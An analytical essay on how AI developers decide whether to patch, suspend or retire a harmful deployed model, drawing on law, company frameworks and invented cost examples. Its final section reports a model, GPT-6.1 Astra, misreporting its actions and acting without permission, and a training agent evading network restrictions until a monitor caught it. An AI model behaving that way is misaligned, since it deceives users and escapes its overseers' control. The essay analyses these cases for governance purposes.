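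Even a recommended replacement may behave differently from the model it replaces. OpenAI suggests gpt-6-luna as the replacement for both the remaining GPT-4o versions and GPT-5 nano, its smallest GPT-5 model. It had earlier recommended the larger gpt-5.6-sol for GPT-4o's first version. One user on the OpenAI Developer Community forum asked the company to keep GPT-4.1 until it had "a Genuine Behavioral Replacement".

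The personal losses are harder to measure. GPT-4o's supporters complained that newer models felt colder and that added safeguards discouraged the relationships they had formed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates ChatGPT Models* describes a user with a chronic illness who called GPT-4o "a lifeline" for managing energy, preparing for medical appointments and coping with flare-ups. OODA Loop's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reports that another user, Estrella, credited it with helping him manage chronic pain and repair his relationship with his parents, and said thousands of people believed they were alive because of it.

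These accounts can't show whether GPT-5.2 would have helped as much, but they are good evidence that suddenly removing a model can hurt its users. Stephanie Johnson, a clinical psychologist quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that some users could grieve as they would for a friend, while healthy users would probably cope. She also thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot.

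A critic cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as evidence against the model, because it had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its removal. But people also campaign to keep a good doctor or a useful medicine, so strong attachment doesn't show whether a model is harmful or helpful. To find out, a developer would have to compare how users fare with the old model and with its replacement.

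Some users may also move to less safe products. For example, GPT-4o's supporters used the API to build their own versions outside ChatGPT and its safety router.

A developer can reduce the distress without keeping the model. It can explain the change in advance, let users adjust the replacement's tone, and direct people who are struggling to human support. Anthropic interviewed Claude Sonnet 3.6 before retiring it, and the model's answers included a request for guidance for users changing models. Anthropic then published a pilot support page for those users.

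### How much notice an emergency allows

Developers' ordinary policies give customers weeks or months to test a replacement. The table compares the minimum periods for API customers with the notice OpenAI gave ChatGPT users in 2026. Microsoft's figure comes from a July 2025 version of its policy.

| Service | Notice before retirement |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, generally available models | At least 6 months |
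| OpenAI API, specialised versions | At least 3 months |
| OpenAI API, preview models | Sometimes only 2 weeks |
| Anthropic API, publicly released models | At least 60 days |
| Microsoft Azure, generally available OpenAI models | At least 60 days |
| ChatGPT, o3 | 90 days |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4.5 | 30 days |
| ChatGPT, GPT-4o | 15 days |

The o3 and GPT-4.5 figures come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Microsoft also sets a date at launch before which it won't retire a model, normally a year away for generally available models. Anthropic gave about six months' notice for Claude Opus 3, but since December 2025 it has stayed close to its minimum, giving 60 to 62 days for each retirement.

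These periods are far too long for a dangerous fault. If the invented health assistant stayed in service unpatched for 60 days, the supplement fault would cost users $6 million, and the drug fault would have a 45% chance of killing at least one person. Over six months, those figures would rise to about $18 million and 84%.

OpenAI promises only "as much notice as reasonably possible" when safety or compliance requires a faster retirement. Anthropic's published policy states no such exception, but it covers retirements rather than suspensions, and the company suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 without waiting 60 days.

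It is hard to check whether an exception applies unless the developer says it is using one. OpenAI gave only three months' notice of the January 2027 shutdown of GPT-4o in the API, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models. It doesn't say in its list of retirements whether the shorter notice was for safety, compliance or some other reason. A user complained on its developer forum that the shutdown came "without required notice".

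In an emergency, a developer can stop the dangerous use at once and give normal notice for everything else. The health assistant could stop answering questions about drug combinations today and keep booking appointments for another 60 days. This works only if the developer can reliably separate the two uses. If it can't, and the harm is severe and permanent, the developer has to withdraw the whole model immediately.

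Preparation can make an immediate withdrawal much less disruptive. The developer can choose a standby model when it launches the main one, test both on the same tasks, and repeat the tests after each update. Customers can set up their software to switch to the standby automatically. They would then have done most of their testing before any emergency and would need the notice period mainly for final adjustments.

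### Keeping a withdrawal reversible

To bring a model back, the developer needs its weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to keep the weights of its publicly released models and of every model in significant internal use from then on. It also promised to write a report on each retired model, including an interview about the model's development and use. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, thezvi praised these steps as going beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

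The commitment covers storage and does not guarantee access. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available to some users after retiring it, but said in February 2026 that it was not promising the same for other models. A few of OpenAI's business customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated computing capacity. A developer that retires a model because it is harmful would also have to end such access.

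To restore a product later, the developer has to keep the model's weights, system prompt, classifiers and tool settings, and the software that ran it. Otherwise it may bring back something that behaves differently from the version it tested. It should also keep the test prompts and results so that it can check the restored product against them.

The return of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows how fast a developer can reverse a withdrawal when everything needed to run the model is still in place. It also shows the risk, since OpenAI brought the model back because users wanted it, and its public explanation set no safety condition. After withdrawing a model for a harmful tendency, a developer should decide what failure rate would allow it back and publish that figure before users protest.

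## What laws and company policies require

A law, a regulator or a developer's own published policy may limit its choice between fixing a model and withdrawing it. As of December 2026, those limits are loose. The rules in force in the EU and in US states mostly require companies to report serious incidents and describe their safety measures, and leave the response to the company. There are two main exceptions. The European Commission can seek the withdrawal of a general-purpose model, and the US government's use of export controls forced a withdrawal in June 2026.

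### What counts as a serious incident in the EU

The EU AI Act regulates AI systems sold or used in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the act's definitions, describes a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
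- a breach of EU legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The European Commission's draft guidelines, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), explain how to apply this definition to high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), serious harm to health includes life-threatening illness, temporary or permanent bodily impairment, and conditions that put someone in hospital or keep them there longer. A chatbot conversation that ends in a psychiatric admission could therefore qualify if the company or a regulator can show that the chatbot contributed.

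The definition covers only harm that has already happened. The developer of the hypothetical health assistant could therefore know about its deadly drug fault for weeks and have no serious incident to report, as long as nobody had died. The supplement fault is a harder case, because each user's loss is too small to count as serious harm to property and the definition has no rule for adding up small losses.

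### Which EU rules apply in December 2026

Article 20 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a duty to withdraw. It applies to high-risk systems, which the act defines by their use, such as screening job applicants, or by their role in a regulated product, such as a medical device. A provider that has reason to think its system violates the act must immediately make it comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". It must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the organisations using the system. If the system presents a risk as the act defines it, the provider must immediately investigate the causes and notify the authorities.

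A patch satisfies Article 20 if it brings the system back into compliance. A breach of the act triggers the duty to correct the system, even if no one has been harmed. For example, a recruitment tool could need correction because its documentation is inadequate.

EU law also defines "withdrawal" narrowly, as stopping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Switching off a system that organisations already use is a "recall", so a developer that disables a model on its API would probably be recalling it.

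The EU AI Act's high-risk rules do not bind anyone yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them days before. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the sensitive uses listed in the act's Annex III. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 20*. A health assistant that counts as a medical device already falls under EU medical device law, which has its own duty to correct, withdraw or recall faulty products.

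Article 55, which already applies, covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, whose failures could spread widely. Their providers must report relevant information about serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The article doesn't require providers to choose the most effective measure.

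A company can use an approved code of practice to show that it complies with Article 55. The Commission's 2025 code for general-purpose models turns "undue delay" into deadlines for a first report, such as ten days after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Companies that sign it also commit to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as necessary, if they find its systemic risks unacceptable. This is the clearest withdrawal commitment that leading developers have accepted, though each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

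Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate".

1. The AI Office evaluates the model. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
2. The office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case.
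3. Otherwise, the Commission can request measures. It can ask for risk reduction only if the evaluation raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk at EU level. The clause on restriction, withdrawal and recall does not repeat that condition.

The second step gives a developer with a credible patch a legal way to keep its model in service. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the power is stronger than the word "request" implies. For a company with €20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

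It is less clear whether the Commission could use Article 93 against an everyday fault, such as bad advice about supplements. The act ties systemic risk to a model's "high-impact capabilities", a phrase that better fits the ability to help with a pathogen.

The table follows the dates in the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Provision | What it does | Position in December 2026 |
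|---|---|---|
| Article 20 | Makes providers correct, withdraw, disable or recall high-risk systems that break the act | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Article 55 | Makes providers of the most capable models report serious incidents | Applies since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| Article 93 | Lets the Commission request restriction, withdrawal or recall of a general-purpose model | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
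| New prohibitions | Ban AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child sexual abuse material | Apply since 2 December 2026 |

The last row matters most for a tool like Grok's image editor. A provider whose product falls under the ban cannot keep the banned function running in the EU while it tries successive patches.

### Withdrawals that authorities have forced

As of early October 2026, two months after its enforcement powers began, the Commission had not publicly used Article 93 to have a model withdrawn. National authorities have acted under other laws. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI under privacy law to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. OpenAI regained access by changing its privacy notices and user controls, without having to retrain the model.

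The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the most important case so far. The US government directive prohibited access by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but didn't explicitly order a shutdown, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 PM Eastern time. By 9:59 PM, according to aicentral's *Grounded*, requests to either model returned an error that pointed users to Claude Opus 4.8. A developer with an older model already running can therefore withdraw a new one worldwide in under five hours.

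Anthropic disputed the reasons for the directive, which gave no details of the security concern. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed identified only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* (Pygas, 2026) reports that the company objected to recalling a deployed model over such a narrow finding. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence that anyone could use to check the company's claim.

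Two days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company can, without contradiction, support such a power and still want the government to state its evidence and the standard the model has to meet. The government stated neither publicly when it used export controls, so those controls are a poor template for future withdrawals, even if officials were right to worry.

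### What US guidance and state laws ask for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023). Under its item Manage 2.4, organisations should have ways to replace, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and the people responsible for doing this should know that they are. The framework also advises organisations to safely stop developing and deploying a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, and not to resume until they can manage the risk.

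A company that follows Manage 2.4 will know before an incident who can switch the model off and how, but Manage 2.4 gives no failure rate or deadline for doing so.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include deaths or injuries caused by stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. A catastrophic risk could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

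A single death could make the invented drug fault a serious incident under the EU definition, but the fault would probably never count as a critical safety incident under California's, because it kills users one at a time and involves no theft, deception or loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That rule might have forced some withdrawals, but later amendments removed it.

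Since August 2025, Illinois law has prohibited companies from offering therapy through AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. A developer whose chatbot acts as a therapist there has to stop that use, no matter how well the chatbot performs. The law sets no procedure for responding to an incident.

The California and New York laws do not require a developer to withdraw a model after an incident. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says recent state laws require companies to publish descriptions of their safety practices, and argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

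California's SB 53 indirectly affects withdrawals. A company that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so a promise in that framework to withdraw a model under certain conditions is enforceable. This also gives companies a reason to promise less. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

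### What the companies' own frameworks promise

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that ties safeguards to a model's dangerous capabilities. They developed these frameworks mainly to decide whether a new model is ready for release. The frameworks are much vaguer about models already in service.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), a model that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, before the company makes a model with certain dangerous capabilities generally available. The company may revise the safety case and the safeguards after release. Neither framework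 sets a failure rate or a number of victims at which the company would withdraw a released model.

Anthropic once had a clearer rule. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* describes the company's pledge, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, not to release models above certain capability levels until it had sufficiently robust safety measures. The October 2024 version of the policy also covered deployed models. If one turned out to need stronger safeguards, and neither those nor interim measures could control the risk, Anthropic would take it down and replace it with a less capable model.

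In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and removed its pledge to pause development when safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This reasoning has some force, because a pause by one company reduces risk only slightly if a less careful rival takes its customers. But it applies poorly to a deployed model. If a health assistant is killing its users, withdrawing it is easier to justify when they can switch to an equally capable rival.

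| Framework | Condition for delaying a release | Condition for pulling a deployed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Required safeguards not ready | Required and interim safeguards both inadequate |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Depends partly on its lead over competitors | No fixed numerical threshold |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards insufficient for a High or Critical model | No fixed numerical threshold |
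| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No adequate safety case | No fixed numerical threshold |

All these thresholds concern capabilities that could help cause a catastrophe, so a fault like GPT-4o's sycophancy would not reach any of them, however many users it affected.

### Anthropic's release pause in November 2026

Nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic still halted the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Amodei announced the halt on 30 November 2026, Scripps News reports. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that the systems that detect and prevent misuse must reach a higher standard before releases resume. Amodei also moved the start of the next model's training from November to January, and said the delay could get longer if safety progress was too slow.

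Anthropic's pause applies only to new models, and existing ones stay in service. Amodei said the training delay was proactive and not a response to any incident. Like OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, it delays a release, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic would withdraw a product that people already pay for. The published condition also has no numerical threshold, so outsiders can't tell when the company has met it.

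Anthropic's decision to delay training its latest AI model by six weeks shows that a company can restrain itself without a binding rule. Amodei, its CEO, called the delay "substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that the company also moved over 100 more technical employees to safety and security work.

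Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors did not obviously punish the company for it. One day's price is weak evidence, since other news also moves shares. Investors might also react quite differently to the loss of a product that already brings in revenue.

### Who can order a withdrawal, and what they stand to lose

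The published frameworks leave final decisions to people inside the company. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. Google DeepMind assigns its reviews to internal governance bodies.

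These people know the most about the model, but they also answer for its revenue, which gives them a conflict of interest. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a fault does $10 million of harm a day to users, while the model earns the company $4 million a day in profit and gives users $1 million a day in benefits they couldn't get elsewhere. Withdrawing the model would cost the company its $4 million a day, but people as a whole would be $5 million a day better off, because $10 million of harm would be prevented and $5 million of profit and benefits lost.

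If the company expects to pay compensation for only 20% of the harm, withdrawing the model would save it $2 million a day in compensation but lose it $4 million a day in profit. A company that considered only money would therefore keep the model running unless it expected to pay for more than 40% of the harm. California's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million, which equals six hours of this model's profit.

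Reputation, conscience and fear of regulation give companies reasons to put safety ahead of revenue, and companies sometimes do. Anthropic held back its first version of Claude in 2022, which probably cost it billions of dollars, according to TIME. But even honest managers can misjudge evidence when one interpretation would cost their company money. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on enthusiastic user ratings despite its expert testers' unease.

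A company can reduce the problem by separating the decision to suspend a feature or model from the decision to bring it back. The person on duty for safety should be able to suspend it immediately, without approval from anyone responsible for sales. Bringing it back should require evidence and a decision by more senior people, preferably including some from outside the company. A mistaken suspension costs the company some hours of revenue. Usually, senior managers have to approve a suspension, which lets the harm continue while they meet.

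Thezvi quotes Amodei's view that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

### Fixed triggers and judgement

A fixed trigger is a rule, set in advance, that requires a company to withdraw a model when a measurable condition is met. The company can choose the trigger before an incident puts revenue at stake, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it. Such checks are nearly impossible when the company promises only to respond appropriately.

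Fixed triggers are hard to apply accurately because a test only estimates how often a model fails. Suppose a company promises to suspend any model that fails more than once in 1,000 uses, and checks this by running 1,000 test prompts and suspending the model if any fail. A model that fails half as often as the limit allows would still have a 39% chance of being suspended, and one that fails twice as often as the limit would have a 14% chance of passing. A larger test can reduce both errors but takes longer.

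A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. A rule to withdraw any model whose safeguards someone had bypassed would remove every leading model from service, since the UK AI Security Institute has bypassed the safeguards of every system it tested. Anthropic essentially complained that the government had applied such a rule in the Fable 5 directive. A better trigger would also depend on what the bypass makes possible, such as detailed weapons help that people can't get from other public sources.

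Judgement handles differences between cases better than fixed rules do. People can consider whether a replacement is worse, whether a fault affects only one feature, or whether a new kind of harm has appeared that no rule covers. However, a company that relies on judgement can always find a reason to delay. Thezvi makes a similar criticism of Amodei's promise to stop if he came to believe that AI could not be built safely, because Amodei doesn't explain how he would find out.

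Fixed triggers make most sense for starting a temporary suspension when a missed alarm could lead to deaths. Judgement is better suited to deciding what happens next, including whether to patch, restore or retire the model, because by then the harm has stopped and there is time to examine the evidence. A fixed rule adds little when the harms are mild or refundable.

A trigger offers little lasting protection if the company can rewrite it, as the history of Anthropic's pledge shows. Amodei now wants the law to require "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety improves to match, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. To help regulators learn when a company has crossed such a threshold, he proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's who check whether a company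 follows its own practices and report incidents, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to admitting them, but thezvi reports that neither has yet given them the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

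## Weighing the answers and reaching a decision

The answers to the five questions can favor different decisions. A fault may be severe but quick to fix, or mild but impossible to patch without making the model much less useful to ordinary users. The developer can patch the model while it stays in service, suspend it until a patch is ready, or retire it and move users to a replacement. One way to compare these options is to estimate how much harm and disruption each would cause everyone affected over the same period.

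### Adding up the loss from each option

For each option,

loss = harm before action + residual harm + lost benefit

Harm before action is the harm the model does to people between the day the developer confirms the fault and the day it patches or withdraws the model. Residual harm is the harm that continues after that, from the patched model or, after a retirement, from the replacement. Lost benefit is the help users go without while they have no model, minus whatever help they can get elsewhere.

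The three terms need a common unit, such as dollars or days of illness. A company can include its own lost profit, but should put it on a separate line so that anyone checking the decision can see whether profit changed the answer.

Consider an invented case that runs for 180 days.

- The faulty model does 10 units of harm a day.
- A patch will be ready on day 10. It will remove 90% of the harm, which leaves 1 unit a day.
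- The developer can withdraw the model at the end of day 1.
- Users without a model lose 6 units of benefit a day.
- The replacement does 1 unit of harm a day and is as useful as the original.

| Option | Harm before action | Lost benefit | Residual harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in service | 10 days × 10 = 100 | 0 | 170 days × 1 = 170 | 270 |
| Suspend, then patch | 1 day × 10 = 10 | 9 days × 6 = 54 | 170 days × 1 = 170 | 234 |
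| Retire, replacement ready on day 30 | 1 day × 10 = 10 | 29 days × 6 = 174 | 150 days × 1 = 150 | 334 |
| Retire, replacement ready on day 1 | 1 day × 10 = 10 | 0 | 179 days × 1 = 179 | 189 |

Retirement is the best option if a replacement is ready on day 1 and the worst if users have to wait until day 30. The developer in this example would therefore gain more from preparing a replacement in advance than from any improvement to the patch.

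Suspending first costs 36 units less than patching in service. Both options end with the same patched model, so the residual harm cancels out, and the gap depends only on the nine days of waiting:

(daily harm − daily lost benefit) × days of waiting = (10 − 6) × 9 = 36

A developer can use this result on the first day, before it knows how good its patch will be. The developer should suspend the model while working on the fix if the model does more harm each day than its absence would, and keep it in service if it does less.

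### Which inputs change the answer

With a replacement due on day 30, suspending the model and then patching it is the cheapest option. The table shows how much each input must change, with the others fixed, before another option becomes cheaper.

| Input | Value in the example | Change that flips the answer | New cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from the faulty model | 10 a day | Below 6 | Patch in service |
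| | | Above about 16 | Retire |
| Lost benefit | 6 a day | Above 10 | Patch in service |
| | | Below 1 | Retire |
| Arrival of the patch | Day 10 | After day 30 | Retire |
| Arrival of the replacement | Day 30 | Before day 10 | Retire |
| Share of harm the patch removes | 90% | Below about 84% | Retire |
| Harm from the replacement | 1 a day | Below about 0.33 | Retire |
| Benefit that the patch destroys | 0 | Above about 0.6 a day | Retire |

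The patched model and the replacement do the same harm in this example, so the better choice is whichever is ready first.

The patch loses its advantage over retirement if it removes only 84% of the harm instead of 90%. AdaSteer, the steering method with the highest correction score on Llama 8B in PatchBench, cut the number of harmful prompts that got through by 83%. Over-refusal is an equally serious risk. If the patched model refuses enough harmless requests to lose a tenth of its benefit, or 0.6 units a day, the total rises by 102 units over 170 days, from 234 to 336. A developer that ignores over-refusal will therefore patch too often.

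The same applies to the replacement. If it were a tenth less useful than the original, retirement would mean losing another 90 units over the 150 days after the replacement arrives.

The better choice can also depend on the length of the period considered. Suppose the replacement does only 0.5 units of harm a day. Over 180 days, suspending and patching still leads to less harm than retiring, at 234 units against 259. Over a year, retiring leads to less harm, at about 352 units against 419, because the replacement's lower daily harm has had time to offset the extra harm from its late arrival. A developer should therefore count the whole time it would otherwise have kept the model in service, not only the weeks of the emergency.

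### When a patch wears off

The sum so far assumes that a patch works as well on day 180 as on day 10. But attackers learn, and they share what works. Suppose the patch removes 90% of the harm at first and loses half its effect every 30 days. It would then remove 45% of the harm by day 40 and 22.5% by day 70. If t is the number of days since the patch arrived, the daily harm is

10 × (1 − 0.9 × 2^(−t/30))

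Adding this up over the remaining 170 days gives

1,700 − 9 × (30 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−170/30)) ≈ 1,318

Without a patch, the model would have done 1,700 units of harm in that time, so the fading patch prevents only 382. Adding the 100 units from before the patch arrived brings the total for patching in service to about 1,418. Suspending the model first lowers the total to about 1,382. The total for retirement is 334, about a quarter as much, even if the replacement takes until day 30.

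A competent developer would not let a patch fade for five months without responding. But even if it restored the patch to full strength every 30 days, the total for patching in service would still be about 682 units. To match the total for retirement, a developer that had suspended the model first would have to restore the patch about every six days once the model was back in service. Some companies could keep that up, since retraining a classifier can be quick, though each new version also needs testing.

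The 30-day figure is invented. To find the real one, a developer has to repeat the same hostile test every few weeks, with testers who know the latest bypasses. A single test on release day can't show whether a patch will cost 270 units or 1,418.

### Keeping options open

During the first days of an incident, a developer often doesn't know whether the fault is as bad as it looks. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied a similar problem, whether to build on a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. An owner who leaves the land alone can still build next year, but one who builds now can't restore the wilderness. If better information will arrive in the meantime, an owner who has already built can't use it to make the decision.

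Arrow and Fisher concluded that the owner should subtract the value of this lost chance, which economists call quasi-option value, from the expected benefits of building. Even an owner who isn't averse to risk and cares only about the average outcome should make this adjustment.

To apply this to a model, suppose a report of a fault has a 50% chance of being a false alarm. If the fault is real, it causes 20 units of harm a day and nobody can patch it. Users again lose 6 units a day without the model, there is no replacement, and an investigation will show in ten days whether the fault is real.

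| Plan | Loss if the fault is real | Loss if it is a false alarm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running for 180 days | 3,600 | 0 | 1,800 |
| Retire now, with no return | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 |
| Suspend for 10 days, then decide | 1,080 | 60 | 570 |
| Keep running for 10 days, then decide | 1,220 | 0 | 610 |

A developer that considered only the first two plans would retire the model. Suspending it for ten days and then deciding saves 510 units on average, because half the time the model can return to service. The developer would lose that saving by deleting the weights on the first day.

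The last plan also keeps the choice open, and its average loss is only 40 units higher than that of suspension. Most of the reduction in loss therefore comes from waiting for the evidence, not from switching the model off in the meantime. But if the fault is real, ten more days of service cause 200 units of harm, which the developer can't undo if the victims have died.

Three things can make the option worth less than it looks. If the investigation finds nothing new, the developer faces the same uncertain decision ten days later. Customers may leave during the suspension and never return, so switching the product back on would not restore its full benefit. Withdrawal can also do permanent harm, for example when patients relied on the model to spot emergencies, and Arrow and Fisher's reasoning then applies to withdrawing the model as well as to keeping it in use.

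In the 180-day example, the developer doesn't have to choose between suspension and retirement on day 1. Suspension and retirement look the same to users until the patch or the replacement arrives, so the developer can suspend the model, work on both, and choose when it has test results for each.

### A rule that forces suspension

The sum counts reversible and irreversible harm alike. A developer can instead adopt a rule in advance to suspend the model, whatever the sum, if a fault could cause severe, irreversible harm and the chance of at least one such case before a fix exceeds a set limit.

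The two approaches often agree, but they conflict in the 180-day example if the lost benefit rises from 6 to 12 units a day and the harm consists of deaths. Patching in service still gives a total loss of 270 units, while suspending first now gives 10 + 108 + 170 = 288. Leaving the model in service therefore has the lower total, but the rule requires suspension, which adds 18 units of loss.

Supporters of the rule can point out that suspension would have the lower total if the true harm were 13 units a day instead of 10. Forecasts of rare failures can easily be wrong by far more than that. Jones and colleagues' estimates of the chance of at least one harmful answer were off by a factor of about 20 on average, so for a rare and deadly fault, a difference of 18 units between the totals is almost meaningless. The rule is also harder to manipulate. A manager who wants to keep a product running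 can adjust seven uncertain inputs until the total supports doing so, but has much less room to adjust a limit that the company published last year.

The main objection is that such rules take too many models out of service. Any model with enough users will eventually contribute to a death, so a rule without a probability limit would keep every popular model out of service. Even with a limit, false alarms add up. Suppose a company gets 20 serious alarms a year, only one of them real, and each leads to a ten-day suspension that does users 60 units of harm. The suspensions then do 1,200 units of harm a year, so the rule is worth having only if the one real fault would have done more harm than that in ten days. Most faults wouldn't, though one that let a model help with a biological weapon easily would.

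A forced suspension can also cause deaths. The hypothetical health assistant saves ten users for every one killed by its drug fault. If a rule took the assistant offline for the 14 days it takes to fix the fault, the suspension would prevent 0.14 deaths on average but cause 1.4.

Anthropic also objected that the Fable 5 directive set a standard that would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied to everyone. This objection applies to a rule that any bypass can trigger, but not to one that also depends on how much harm the bypass makes possible.

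Anthropic has since made a weaker promise of its own. For the most severe bypasses, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple power grids or banks, it says it will start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It does not commit to suspending the model while it works on the patch.

A forced-suspension rule is worth having for the first days of an incident that could cause deaths. It should cover only the smallest part of the product that the developer can reliably separate, and make an exception when the suspension would do comparable permanent harm. Once the harm has stopped, the sum is a better guide than the rule for deciding what to do next.

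### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model. It had planned to launch the update in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", CBS News reported. The model was not always honest about what it had done and sometimes acted without the user's permission, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

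This decision is separate from another OpenAI incident in the same month, which involved a different model and so is not evidence about GPT-6.1 Astra. On 20 September, an agent in training got around network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later.

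The potential severity of the harm is mostly unknown. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did could do serious damage if it has access to someone's files and accounts, and the false report would delay discovery. But OpenAI didn't publish how often either failure occurred. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that the information released so far didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. He still thought the decision was obviously right, and compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is a little unfair, since all brakes sometimes fail and regulators care about how often, but it does explain why OpenAI needed to know the failure rate.

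The cause probably lay in the weights. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the habit of stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Training that rewards a model for finishing tasks could plausibly teach it both to persist and to ignore limits. OpenAI had not established this when it made the decision, and planned to investigate the cause. It therefore dropped this version and reportedly kept the underlying model for further training, which makes sense if the fault came from the latest round of training and not from pretraining.

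There was no public patch to assess. OpenAI might have retrained the model until it passed the tests it had failed, but Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford told the Science Media Centre that this would not necessarily address the underlying problem. He wanted evidence that any improvement held beyond those tests. Monitoring was another option, and OpenAI was already monitoring GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever outside users ran it with tools. It isn't known why monitoring wasn't enough for GPT-6.1.

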